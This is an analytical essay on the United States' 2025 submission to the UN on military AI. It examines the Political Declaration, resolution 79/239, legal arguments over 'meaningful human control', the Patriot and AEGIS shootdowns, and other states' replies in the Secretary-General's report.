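# The United States' 2025 submission to the UN on military AI

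## How the UN came to ask states about military AI, 2023 to early 2025

In 2025 the United States sent the United Nations a short paper on artificial intelligence (AI) in the military domain, after the General Assembly invited all states to give their views. *Artificial Intelligence in the military domain and its implications* describes American policy as the "gold standard" and opposes any new UN process to regulate the technology. The position matters because the United States had spent two years recruiting other governments to its own voluntary declaration on military AI, and because it had voted for the resolution that invited states' views.

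### What military AI covers

Governments have no agreed definition of AI, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The United States uses a broad one, which counts a machine as AI if it can do work that would otherwise take human intelligence, such as spotting patterns or predicting events. This definition covers more than weapons. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), a Department of Defense news article, lists payroll, accounting, recruitment and promotion among the military uses. Other states have mentioned predictive maintenance (estimating when an engine will need repair), logistics, procurement and training simulations, according to the Secretary-General's later summary of their views, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (United Nations,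 2025).

Two other uses are closer to combat. Intelligence software searches large volumes of imagery and other data for signs of a threat. Decision-support systems offer commanders options, which may include targets. These systems don't fire weapons, but a bad recommendation can get the wrong people killed, so the distinction between weapons and other military uses of AI is not entirely clear.

Before 2024, states' talks on military AI were mostly about autonomous weapons and took place in Geneva, in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The Group has never agreed on a definition of these systems, but broadly they are weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. States set up the Group in 2016,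 and in 2019 the treaty's members endorsed guiding principles it had drafted. It has produced little since, because it decides by consensus and a few states can block a decision. An American Journal of International Law note, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), found that a clear majority of states favoured a binding instrument but that there was no agreement to negotiate one. The United States opposed a binding instrument and preferred documents that spell out how existing law applies. In May 2023 it and six allies proposed draft articles of that kind, which the Group did not adopt.

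Much of the quarrel is about "meaningful human control", a proposed standard for how far people must control the use of force. Its supporters want it to guarantee that a person can answer for the decision behind every attack, but it is unclear how much control counts as meaningful. A soldier who approves a computer's list of targets after a few seconds' glance has some control, though perhaps not much if he has no way to check the list. A missile-defence crew switches on a system that then shoots down incoming rockets faster than anyone could approve each shot. A strict standard might outlaw this kind of defence, which armies have relied on for decades, and it is hard to see what a standard loose enough to allow both cases would forbid.

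Governments have disagreed over how to describe the human role in using autonomous weapons. In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a treaty by 2026 that would ban weapons operating "without human control or oversight" and unable to comply with humanitarian law. American officials had written earlier that year of "appropriate levels of human judgment". A commander can exercise judgment when deciding to deploy a weapon, whereas control suggests some power over it afterwards. By 2025 the United States was dismissing "meaningful human control" as a slogan.

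### The Political Declaration

On 16 February 2023, the State Department unveiled the American alternative to a treaty, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It did so in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands organised the summit with South Korea, outside the UN, and included companies and campaigners as well as governments. Representatives of 57 governments agreed on a separate, general "call to action", including China but not Russia, which the organisers had not invited.

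That first version had twelve points, reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. No other state publicly signed it, and American diplomats spent the following months negotiating a version that others would accept. On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration. *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI rules, dates the revised text to 9 November.

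The November revision cut the February text from twelve points to ten. The biggest loss was the commitment that states should "maintain human control and involvement" for all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, attributed the cut to states that feared that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimise them. This explanation is plausible, and it means that objections from the disarmament side, rather than any wish to automate a launch, led to the clause's removal. The United States kept the same commitment in its 2022 nuclear policy and in a joint statement with France and the United Kingdom.

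The drafters moved the other missing point, a promise to keep talking, to the closing commitments, though Depp thought they had abandoned it. They did drop a line from that point on applying the practices to exports of military AI.

The November text differed from the February text in several smaller ways. It dropped the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the measure on care. States no longer had to publish their principles, only to adopt and implement them. The February text called for engineers to build in the ability to shut down a misbehaving system, but the November text listed this only as one example of an appropriate safeguard. It also added a warning about automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine too readily) and a request that states consider using AI to protect civilians.

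Vergun reprinted the ten measures word for word on a US government site. In plain words, they are these:

1. Armed forces should adopt the principles and put them into practice.
2. States should take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of military AI within international law, and should consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians.
3. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence applications, including weapons.
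4. States should act early to minimise unintended bias.
5. Personnel should take appropriate care when they develop, deploy or use military AI.
6. A state's own defence staff should be able to understand and audit the methods, data and design behind a system.
7. Anyone who uses a system, or approves its use, should have enough training to know its limits and resist automation bias.
8. Every system should have an explicit, well-defined use, and engineers should design it for that use.
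9. States should test safety, security and effectiveness rigorously over a system's whole life. If it goes on learning in service, they should check that its critical safety features have not degraded.
10. States should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

Steene, a Pentagon adviser who had helped to develop the Declaration, and Jenks, who advised the US Army on the law of war, discussed these measures in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). They explained that the fourth measure covers only "unintended" bias because some bias is deliberate. For example, an army short of air-defence officers may want its promotion software to favour them. They traced that measure to the Department of Defense's own ethical principles, and gave the Department's senior-level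 reviews of autonomous weapons as an example of the third. By endorsing the Declaration, the United States was therefore promising to do many things it already did.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is not legally binding, and Steene and Jenks stressed that it neither adds to nor changes anyone's obligations under international law. It also does not provide for verification. Endorsing states undertake to "release appropriate information" about how they implement the measures, but each state decides what is appropriate. Steene and Jenks read the sixth measure as giving no one outside a state's own defence establishment a right to audit. The Declaration rules out no weapon, target or use of AI, and it sets no consequences for ignoring the measures. It is best read as a list of good management practices, which may well prevent accidents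 but would not stop a government from doing something it had decided to do.

Campaigners made that complaint from the start. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine the treaty effort. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was milder, describing the Declaration as a positive signal that did not adequately address the risks. Both comments were about the February version, which still contained the nuclear clause.

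Support for the Declaration grew quickly and then slowed. It had 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, 47 later that month, 54 by March 2024 and 58 in March 2025. More than half of the early endorsers were European; others included Japan, Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic. China did not endorse it. Depp, who on the whole welcomed the Declaration, pointed out that a norm changes little if the states agreeing to it already follow it, and that the states worth winning over are those that would otherwise behave differently.

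The endorsing states held their first plenary meeting near Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) counted 161 participants from 60 countries. Of those countries, 46 had endorsed the text and 14 came as observers, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). They formed three working groups, which between them took on every measure except the general first one:

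| Working group | Leaders | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Well-defined uses, testing, safeguards |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Training, auditable documentation, appropriate care |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews, senior officials, unintended bias |

Austria, which appears in the table, had joined Brazil and Chile in 2018 in proposing that the Geneva group negotiate a binding treaty, so at least one government saw no contradiction between the two routes.

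The plan was for all the participating governments to meet again in 2025. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, told Breaking Defense that a separate forum was useful because governments could discuss their practical difficulties with one another behind closed doors. The UN brings together all countries on all issues, she said, and conferences such as REAIM include activists. At that stage Washington did not rule out discussing military AI at the UN. It had just steered a resolution on civilian AI through the General Assembly that deliberately left out military uses, and a senior official said there were ample places to discuss those, "including in the UN system".

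### Resolution 79/239

The second REAIM summit met in Seoul in September 2024. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint" there, but China and roughly 30 others did not, according to *International Guidelines for Military AI*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had organised the first summit, then submitted a draft resolution to the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. More than 60 delegations co-sponsored it. South Korea's delegate said the aim was to bring many countries into the dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The committee approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, on 6 November 2024, the day after the US presidential election.

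The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on AI in the military domain, on 24 December 2024. In its cautious text, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), states affirm that international law applies to military AI at every stage from design to decommissioning. They acknowledge possible benefits, such as better protection of civilians, and dangers such as an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. They compromised on human control, with a preamble that refers to safeguards including "measures that relate to human judgment and control over the use of ...". This wording includes both of the rival terms, "judgment" and "control", but omits "meaningful".

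In paragraph 7 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to seek states' views on the opportunities and challenges that military AI poses for international peace and security, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". It asked him to summarise the replies, catalogue existing and emerging proposals for norms, attach the replies, and report to the Assembly's next session "for further discussion by States". In paragraph 8 it also invited views from international and regional organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry.

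Resolution 79/239 focused on other areas because the Geneva group was already dealing with autonomous weapons. Its preamble stresses that the two discussions should complement each other. In the same session, the Assembly also adopted a separate resolution on autonomous weapons, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions. That left resolution 79/239 to cover subjects that no UN body had taken up, including the decision-support systems that help to choose targets.

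The UN General Assembly's voting record shows 159 states in favour, 2 against (North Korea and Russia) and 5 abstaining (Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia), with 27 not voting. The United States voted in favour, as did China, which had joined neither the Political Declaration nor the Seoul blueprint. Russia, Iran and Israel had asked for votes on the resolution and on individual paragraphs, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024), and paragraph 7 passed in a separate vote by 144 to 2, with 7 abstentions.

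Voting for the resolution committed the United States to very little. The resolution produced a report and an item on the next session's agenda, but it did not set up a negotiation or a standing body. The United States could therefore support it and still oppose a new regulatory process, as it later did.

Joe Biden's administration had launched the Declaration and voted for the resolution. Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, less than four weeks after the vote, and his administration would oppose the follow-up resolution that November. On 12 February 2025 the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs sent a diplomatic note asking all member and observer states for their views, which gave the new administration just over eight weeks to reply. The UN reprinted the replies that arrived by 11 April in the annexes to the Secretary-General's report and posted later ones online.

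## What the United States told the UN in 2025

The American reply is four pages long. It has an introduction and three sections, which cover the opportunities of military AI, American policy as the "gold standard" (a phrase that appears four times) and "the peril of over-regulation". Resolution 79/239 had asked states to focus on areas other than autonomous weapons, and the United States expects some of the most significant effects of AI to be in such areas, including maintenance and logistics. But its legal argument relies largely on examples of weapons, and American diplomats had already made much of the case in 2018, in papers for the Geneva group on autonomous weapons.

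### Faster decisions and fewer civilian deaths

The United States says AI can help personnel make better decisions faster, partly by taking over tedious work. It links this efficiency to humanitarian goals, reasoning that professional, law-abiding armed forces want to avoid civilian deaths and needless destruction. It therefore sees a "basic convergence" between fighting efficiently and limiting the harm of war.

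The humanitarian uses come from the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper with far more detail. The main one is helping commanders notice civilians, for instance by having software search hours of surveillance video. The other four are munitions that destroy or disarm themselves, better forecasts of an attack's effects, automated tracking and engagement of targets, and less need to fire back at once in self-defence. In the last case, a robot could scout ahead of a patrol, so that soldiers who meet an ambush have time to work out where the shots are coming from. The United States repeated the whole list in *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva group.

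The best evidence in the 2018 working paper concerns guided weapons. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Fewer bombs presumably meant fewer stray ones. The same conclusion is harder to draw about software that speeds up the choice of targets. An army that finds targets ten times faster may attack ten times as many, and more civilians could die even if each attack did less harm. In 2018 the United States mostly wrote that these technologies "could" reduce the risk to civilians. By 2025, without offering new evidence, it wrote that military efficiency "will save lives".

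### The legal argument

The United States argues from the Law of War, its term for what most states call international humanitarian law. The argument has five steps:

1. A weapon is lawful unless a rule prohibits it. States don't need permission to use a new one.
2. Novelty does not make a weapon illegal, and nobody should presume restrictions on a state's right to develop it.
3. No rule prohibits AI as such. Armed forces have used computers for decades "without legal controversy", from artillery firing tables to the AEGIS and Patriot air-defence systems.
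4. The rules on attacks apply whatever means an attacker uses, including AI.
5. States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain legally responsible for what they do with AI.

The second step resembles the reasoning in the 1927 *Lotus* judgment, in which an international court held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in armed conflict. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 11 April 2025, it agrees with the United States that humanitarian law does not explicitly prohibit military AI, that commanders may use it, and that people rather than machines must comply with the law. The United Nations printed a shorter version of the submission in Annex II of the Secretary-General's report, A/80/78.

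The disagreement starts at the first step. The law bans some weapons for their effects even if no rule names them, including any that nobody can direct at a specific military target. The ICRC argues that this ban already covers some AI weapons. It reasons that anyone who launches an autonomous weapon must be able to predict its effects with reasonable certainty, or they cannot know whether it will strike a military objective. If the software is so opaque that the user cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do, the user lacks control over the effects and the weapon is "indiscriminate by nature".

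The ICRC seems to conclude too quickly that an opaque system is unpredictable. Soldiers rely on plenty of equipment they could not explain, and thorough testing can show how a system behaves even if nobody knows why. The ICRC has a better point about the tests themselves, which is that enemies adapt and deceive, so the data used to train a system may soon stop resembling the war that soldiers are fighting. It made this point about decision-support systems, but the point applies to weapons too.

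The American argument is weakest at the third step. The broad American definition of AI covers even the fire-control computers on Second World War ships. Decades of such use show that states accept computers in war, but they show much less about systems that learn from data, whose behavior their designers cannot always foresee. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) acknowledged that AI systems often work in ways that are opaque to their operators, and pointed to Pentagon research on systems that could explain themselves.

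That 2018 paper also relied on the Martens Clause, a treaty provision from 1899 under which general principles of humanity protect people in war where no specific rule applies. The 2025 paper does not mention the clause. The American legal position may not have changed, since the United States still refers to existing "principles and rules", but the 2025 paper makes the law look more permissive than the 2018 paper did.

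The ICRC wants binding new rules that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, states would limit the targets to objects that are military by nature, restrict the area, duration and number of attacks, keep the weapons away from civilians, and where feasible ensure that a person can supervise them and switch them off. The ICRC has asked for such rules since 2021 and repeated the call with the UN in August 2026, as JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reported. The rules would probably not outlaw missile defence, although a strict reading of the limit on use near civilians could prohibit a battery that defends a city.

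The ICRC recommended that armed forces test decision-support software against realistic civilian behaviour, take measures against bias, train users to question its output, and keep it out of nuclear command and control. It accepted that such measures could be set out in policy or guidance as well as law. On the subject of resolution 79/239, the ICRC is therefore closer to the United States than the tone of the US submission suggests.

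### The "gold standard"

The United States cites several documents to support its claim to the gold standard. In its first AI strategy, in 2018, the Department of Defense promised to lead in the responsible use of AI and to adopt it faster. Directive 2311.01 governs the Department's Law of War programme, including how possible violations are reported and investigated. The United States confirms that the directive applies when personnel use AI. It also refers to general requirements for testing and safety, and to a policy on autonomy in weapons that it calls the first of its kind but does not name.

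That policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires engineers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must pass realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request further input from its operator. The display must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs. With some exceptions, three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it.

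These are serious requirements, and because the Department publishes them, outsiders can see what it has promised. The paper doesn't compare them with any other country's rules, so readers can't tell from it whether they are a gold standard. They are also internal policy. A deputy secretary of defense cancelled the 2012 directive by signing the 2023 one, and a successor could replace the 2023 directive without asking any other government.

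The United States rejects "meaningful human control" as vague, but its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", seems no clearer. In its 2018 paper on human-machine interaction, the United States called "appropriate" a "flexible term" and explained that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, complained that the revised directive had kept the 2012 wording and missed a chance to clear up its ambiguity.

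The American phrase covers judgment, which "control" can miss. In an example from the 2018 paper, an operator who reflexively approves whatever a weapon recommends may have plenty of control but exercises hardly any judgment. The directive's rules on testing, training and displays also give the phrase some content, but they mostly help a weapon do what its commander intends and don't set a minimum level of human thought.

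Vague wording is also less risky for a government in an internal policy, which it interprets for itself, than in a treaty that rivals could accuse it of breaking. But the law of war already contains vague standards that the United States accepts, such as the rule against civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage. Vagueness alone therefore seems a weak reason to reject a rule, and the United States probably cares more about who would interpret it.

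### Patriot and AEGIS

Patriot, one of the paper's examples of accepted automation, shows that control and judgment do not always go together. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists many contributory factors. The Tornado's identification transponder had a fault its crew did not know about. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the Patriot crew saw little of the wider air picture. The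 computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were far broader than the Iraqi threat justified. Training had taught the Patriot crew to engage early and "to trust the Patriot system". If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April two batteries and a command centre all mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Each unit became more confident because of the others' reports, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot. The military disciplined nobody for either incident. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that American investigators found no negligence in the Tornado case and concluded that the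 missile crew had followed existing procedures.

The Defense Science Board, a panel of independent advisers to the Pentagon, then reviewed the system as a whole. Its *Patriot System Performance* (2005) blamed an identification system that had performed very poorly, air-defence units that could not share what they saw, and an operating protocol that was "largely automatic". Such a protocol suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 flights for every missile. Even a system that misread only one flight in 10,000 would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. The panel recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training.

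People decided to fire in both cases, so Patriot was under human control in the simplest sense. But the crews had too little time and information to exercise much judgment.

The United States can reasonably reply that Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success, and that those missiles killed nobody. No gunner could have done this by hand. In 2018 the United States concluded that such accidents often result from operator error, which better training and adherence to procedures could prevent, and the directive contains rules on both training and displays. On this view, the remedy is better engineering and practice at home, and a treaty that only required a human decision would not have saved either aircraft.

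That reply is largely convincing for missile defence. But "operator error" only partly explains the Tornado shootdown, because the crew did what they had been trained to do, using criteria that others had programmed. The Department of Defense also exempts operator-supervised systems from senior review if they defend bases or ships against sudden attacks and target objects rather than people. This exemption probably covers the normal use of Patriot and AEGIS, so one of the strictest checks in American policy would not apply to the kind of weapon that caused these accidents.

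In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser equipped with the US Navy's AEGIS system, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. In December 2024 another cruiser of the same class, USS Gettysburg, mistook two returning American jets for anti-ship missiles and destroyed one after its crew had ejected, according to Task & Purpose. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reported that naval investigators blamed a series of missteps and a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The phrase "without legal controversy" is therefore true only in the narrow sense that Iran's case was about a particular attack and did not challenge the use of computers in air defence.

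### The case against new rules

In its section on over-regulation, the United States promises to "resist" restrictions that would hold back legitimate innovation. It argues that AI will be appropriate in more situations as engineers improve it. It warns that ill-conceived limits, or vague standards such as "meaningful human control", could hamper research, outlaw things that armed forces have done for decades and prevent uses that would save lives.

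This is a reasonable warning against badly drafted rules. A requirement to aim by hand, for example, would have let missiles through in 2003. But the warning is not an argument against every rule. When the United States praised self-destructing munitions in 2018, it cited treaties in support, including a 1907 convention on naval mines and the landmines protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. States had written technical safeguards into binding law, and the United States observed in the same paper that the technology had kept improving.

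The United States asserts in a single sentence that a new regulatory process under UN auspices would be "inappropriate" and would undermine efforts to strengthen international peace and security. It does not explain how. In 2018 it argued that new standards would soon be obsolete. That argument might have supported the objection, although it applies more to fixed technical rules than to talks. The United States objects only to a regulatory process, not to discussion in general. It commits to keep taking part in multilateral talks, including the Geneva group, and encourages other states to do the same.

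The Political Declaration appears only in this section, in one paragraph of fewer than 90 words, after a much longer case for American national policy. The United States describes it as a forum in which governments can discuss practical steps. It mentions three of the ten measures (training, well-defined uses and testing) and gives the latest count of endorsing states. It does not mention the 2024 plenary or the working groups, propose another meeting or invite more states to join. The paper makes the Declaration look like a useful supplement to American policy and gives little sign of how much effort American diplomats put into it in 2023.

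### What the paper leaves out

The General Assembly had asked about challenges as well as opportunities. The United States concedes in its conclusion that integrating AI into armed forces poses challenges, but it does not identify any, and its submission has no section on risks. The United States also warns twice against speculation. The submission does not mention escalation, nuclear weapons, bias, human rights law or the REAIM summits.

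Some of these omissions are odd, because the United States had already taken a position on each subject. It had committed itself to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In the AI ethical principles included in its 2023 directive, the Department of Defense promised to minimise unintended bias. The United States had also endorsed the blueprint at the Seoul summit and voted for resolution 79/239, in which states affirmed that human rights law applies to military AI. The absence of these commitments from a short paper does not show that the new administration had dropped them.

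The silence on escalation is harder to excuse because the question was about international peace and security. The United States claims that military AI can increase stability but barely explains how. It counts speed among the main benefits, yet speed may reduce stability. The ICRC warned that faster operations raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation, and several states told the United Nations the same. The Tornado crew died because soldiers had about a minute to act on a computer's mistake, and a similar mistake about a rival power's aircraft could start a war.

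## The Secretary-General's report and what other states said, 2025

The American reply is in UNODA's online document library but was not printed in the Secretary-General's report, A/80/78, which the United Nations issued on 5 June 2025. The report's first annex contains the views of 31 states and the European Union, all received by 11 April. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin write in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the report was the first by a Secretary-General on military AI.

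The United States' paper is undated. It counts the states endorsing the Political Declaration "as of March 2025", so it was almost certainly written no earlier than that month. It also says the Secretary-General's report "could contribute" to a better discussion, which suggests that the report had not yet been published. This is weak evidence, because Australia (2025) addressed its views to the report on 7 August, two months after publication. Canada's reply is also undated and missing from the annex.

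### American phrases in the summary

The wording of the report offers a better clue. Before the annexes, the drafters summarised states' views without naming the states, using phrases such as "the view was expressed". Four passages closely resemble the American paper:

| Paragraph | UN summary | US submission | Closest printed reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | International law "did not categorically prohibit the use of AI capabilities" | No Law of War rule "prohibits the use of AI capabilities as such" | None makes the point directly |
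| 34 | "Meaningful human control" could "hamper legitimate research" | Such standards threaten to "hamper legitimate research" | Russia: the term has no legal bearing and politicises the talks |
| 47 | States should avoid "restrictions that would stymie legitimate innovation" | The US will resist "restrictions that would stymie legitimate innovation" | Lithuania: states should avoid excessive restrictions "that hinder AI innovation" |
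| 54 | A new UN process "would be inappropriate at this time" | A new regulatory process "would be inappropriate" | Russia: additional forums seem "counterproductive" |

The similarities in paragraphs 28 and 54 could be coincidence, but those in paragraphs 34 and 47 are less likely to be. Argentina, Lithuania, the Netherlands and South Korea all worried about innovation, but none of the printed replies uses the word "stymie" or argues that "meaningful human control" would hamper research. Indonesia came closest to the American complaint about vagueness. It noted that states had yet to agree on what "meaningful" entails, but it wanted them to settle the meaning rather than drop the term.

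The American paper most likely missed the April deadline for printing but reached the drafters before they finished the summary. It would then have arrived between 11 April and 5 June. This is an inference, and other explanations are possible. *Human Responsibility Retained*, published by the Lieber Institute, reports that American diplomats had already objected to "meaningful human control" in Geneva in March 2025. The United States had also sent the Secretary-General a 16-page paper on autonomous weapons in 2024. Another late reply could have contained the phrases, or the Americans could have borrowed them from the report. But the UN presented the summary as drawn from replies to resolution 79/239, and the printed replies do not account for this wording.

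If the report's drafters had the American text, they changed its meaning slightly. In paragraph 54, an unnamed state objects to any new process, not just a regulatory one, though only for now.

### Escalation and nuclear weapons

Other governments, including close American allies, discussed the danger of escalation, which the United States had left out. The United Kingdom expected AI to greatly shorten the time for decisions in a conflict, and feared that a rush for strategic advantage could lead countries to use it in legally or ethically unacceptable ways. The Netherlands considered speed and scale the main military benefits of AI but thought they could also make wars more intense and lethal. Switzerland gave the example of a system that mistakes routine troop movements for hostile ones and prompts the country using it to strike first. Pakistan worried that AI-assisted surveillance could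 give a government false confidence that it could destroy an enemy's nuclear forces.

Some of these scenarios are hypothetical, and the United States had warned against "speculation over hypothetical capabilities". But the Patriot crews of 2003 made a similar mistake with much simpler software, so such errors between states in a crisis are plausible.

Japan welcomed the joint promise on human control of nuclear weapons that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022, and called on the other nuclear powers to make the same promise. The American paper had not mentioned it.

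### Where states should talk

The table compares the American position with thirteen of the printed replies. "No position" means only that the reply did not take one.

| | New UN process | New rules | Human control | Political Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposes a regulatory one | Opposes new prohibitions or restrictions | Rejects "meaningful human control" | Leads it |
| Israel | No position; values inclusive talks | Wants an incremental approach | Responsible chain of human command | Recently endorsed it |
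| United Kingdom | Wants UN talks based on the report | Open to norms and arms control agreements | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Welcomes its progress |
| Japan | No position | Wants flexible governance | Human involvement is essential | Strongly supports it |
| South Korea | Wants UN talks alongside other forums | Considers binding rules premature | Appropriate human involvement | Sees it as a complement |
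| Austria | No position; values existing forums | Wants a treaty on autonomous weapons | Stresses human agency | Endorsed it; co-chairs a working group |
| Singapore | Favours a UN working group | Wants governance frameworks | Developers and users are responsible | Endorsed it |
| European Union | Welcomes the UN's attention | Wants to study possible frameworks | Human judgment and control over force | Calls it valuable |
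| Russia | Opposes additional forums | Opposes new restrictions | Accepts control; rejects "meaningful human control" | Does not mention it |
| China | Supports a UN role | Wants frameworks based on broad consensus | Weapons must stay under human control | Does not mention it |
| India | No position | Would regulate uses, not technology | Human judgment and oversight | Does not mention it |
| Pakistan | Prefers existing UN bodies for now | Wants a binding protocol on autonomous weapons | Human control, especially of nuclear weapons | Does not mention it |
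| Egypt | Wants a single UN platform | Wants a binding ban on some autonomous weapons | Human judgment and control throughout | Does not mention it |
| Iran | Wants consensus-based UN talks | Prefers binding agreements | No position | Does not mention it |

Fourteen of the 31 states mentioned the Declaration, and none criticized it. Lithuania and Japan hoped that more states would join, which the United States had not asked for in its paper. Israel repeated several of the Declaration's measures almost word for word and looked forward to its future meetings, although the United States had not proposed any.

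Most of these supporters wanted the Declaration to work alongside the UN. South Korea described the Declaration, the REAIM summits, the Geneva group and discussions at the UN as mutually reinforcing. Singapore went further and favoured an open-ended working group, a UN body that any member state can join. Even Canada, a leader of one of the Declaration's working groups, did not mention the Declaration in its reply and asked for future General Assembly resolutions to go further than the first.

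Australia was closer to the American view. It called REAIM and the Declaration "preeminent forums" and did not want discussions to become "inaccessible and diffuse". Germany, which had co-chaired the working group on oversight with Austria, thought existing processes provided an excellent framework. But Australia also recommended the First Committee, a UN body, and neither government suggested that a new UN process would harm international security.

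Governments outside the Declaration were less satisfied with such forums. Egypt wanted to bring the various initiatives under the UN and discuss them on a "single-track" platform. It did not think the Geneva group could serve as that platform, because the group's membership is not universal and its mandate covers only autonomous weapons. Pakistan proposed dividing the work among existing UN bodies. The Conference on Disarmament, which negotiates arms treaties by consensus, would address nuclear risks, and the Disarmament Commission, which includes every UN member, would draft guidelines. A working group could follow if needed.

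Among the printed replies, only Russia's opposed additional forums outright. Russia preferred the Geneva group and the Disarmament Commission, and dismissed the REAIM summits as divisive meetings organised by Western states. It also objected to discussing the subject in any "narrow forum" without most UN members, which would rule out the Declaration too. The United States and Russia therefore both supported keeping the Geneva group, where either can block a result, but disagreed about which other forums should exist.

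### New rules

The American warning about over-regulation was aimed mostly at proposals outside the main subject of resolution 79/239. Austria, Egypt, Mexico and Pakistan wanted binding law on autonomous weapons. Far fewer governments asked for binding rules on military AI in general. Iran preferred such rules to voluntary norms, Serbia called for mandatory legal and ethical frameworks, and El Salvador saw binding law as an eventual goal that states could work towards through standards of responsible behaviour.

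Several partners of the United States shared its worry about innovation. South Korea thought that overly restrictive talks could stifle it, and Japan feared that singling out particular technologies as problems would discourage civilian research. France opposed automatic, overly broad prohibitions on research and wanted any talks to give priority to existing law. But it also proposed a dedicated UN process, perhaps in the First Committee, to agree on guiding principles by consensus. France's position is a good reply to the American paper because this process would be unlikely to produce the rules Washington feared.

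Lithuania made a better argument against restrictions than any in the American paper. It warned against excessive limits, "especially if irresponsible States refuse to accept" them. Lithuania borders Russia, so it has good reason to fear rules that only its own side would obey. That fear is also a reason to negotiate with rivals, and neither Russia nor China had joined the Declaration.

Switzerland identified a difficulty with relying on existing law alone. Programmers could build an overly permissive reading of the law into a system, such as a broad definition of a lawful target, and an army could then apply it on a large scale. The American argument that the same rules apply whatever the technology does not address this problem, which lies in how the rules are interpreted.

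Unlike most of the other states, Iran considered it "premature" to assert that international law, including humanitarian law, fully applies to AI, and suggested that the law might need to adapt. Resolution 79/239 had affirmed that international law does apply, and the United States agreed with the majority on this point.

Egypt and the United States also disagreed about which uses mattered most. The American paper emphasised uses other than weapons, while Egypt wanted talks to concentrate on command and target selection, and on offensive rather than defensive systems, because it thought logistics and surveillance less disruptive. Egypt's priorities seem sounder for a discussion of international security, although surveillance and target selection overlap, since commanders can use information from surveillance software to choose targets.

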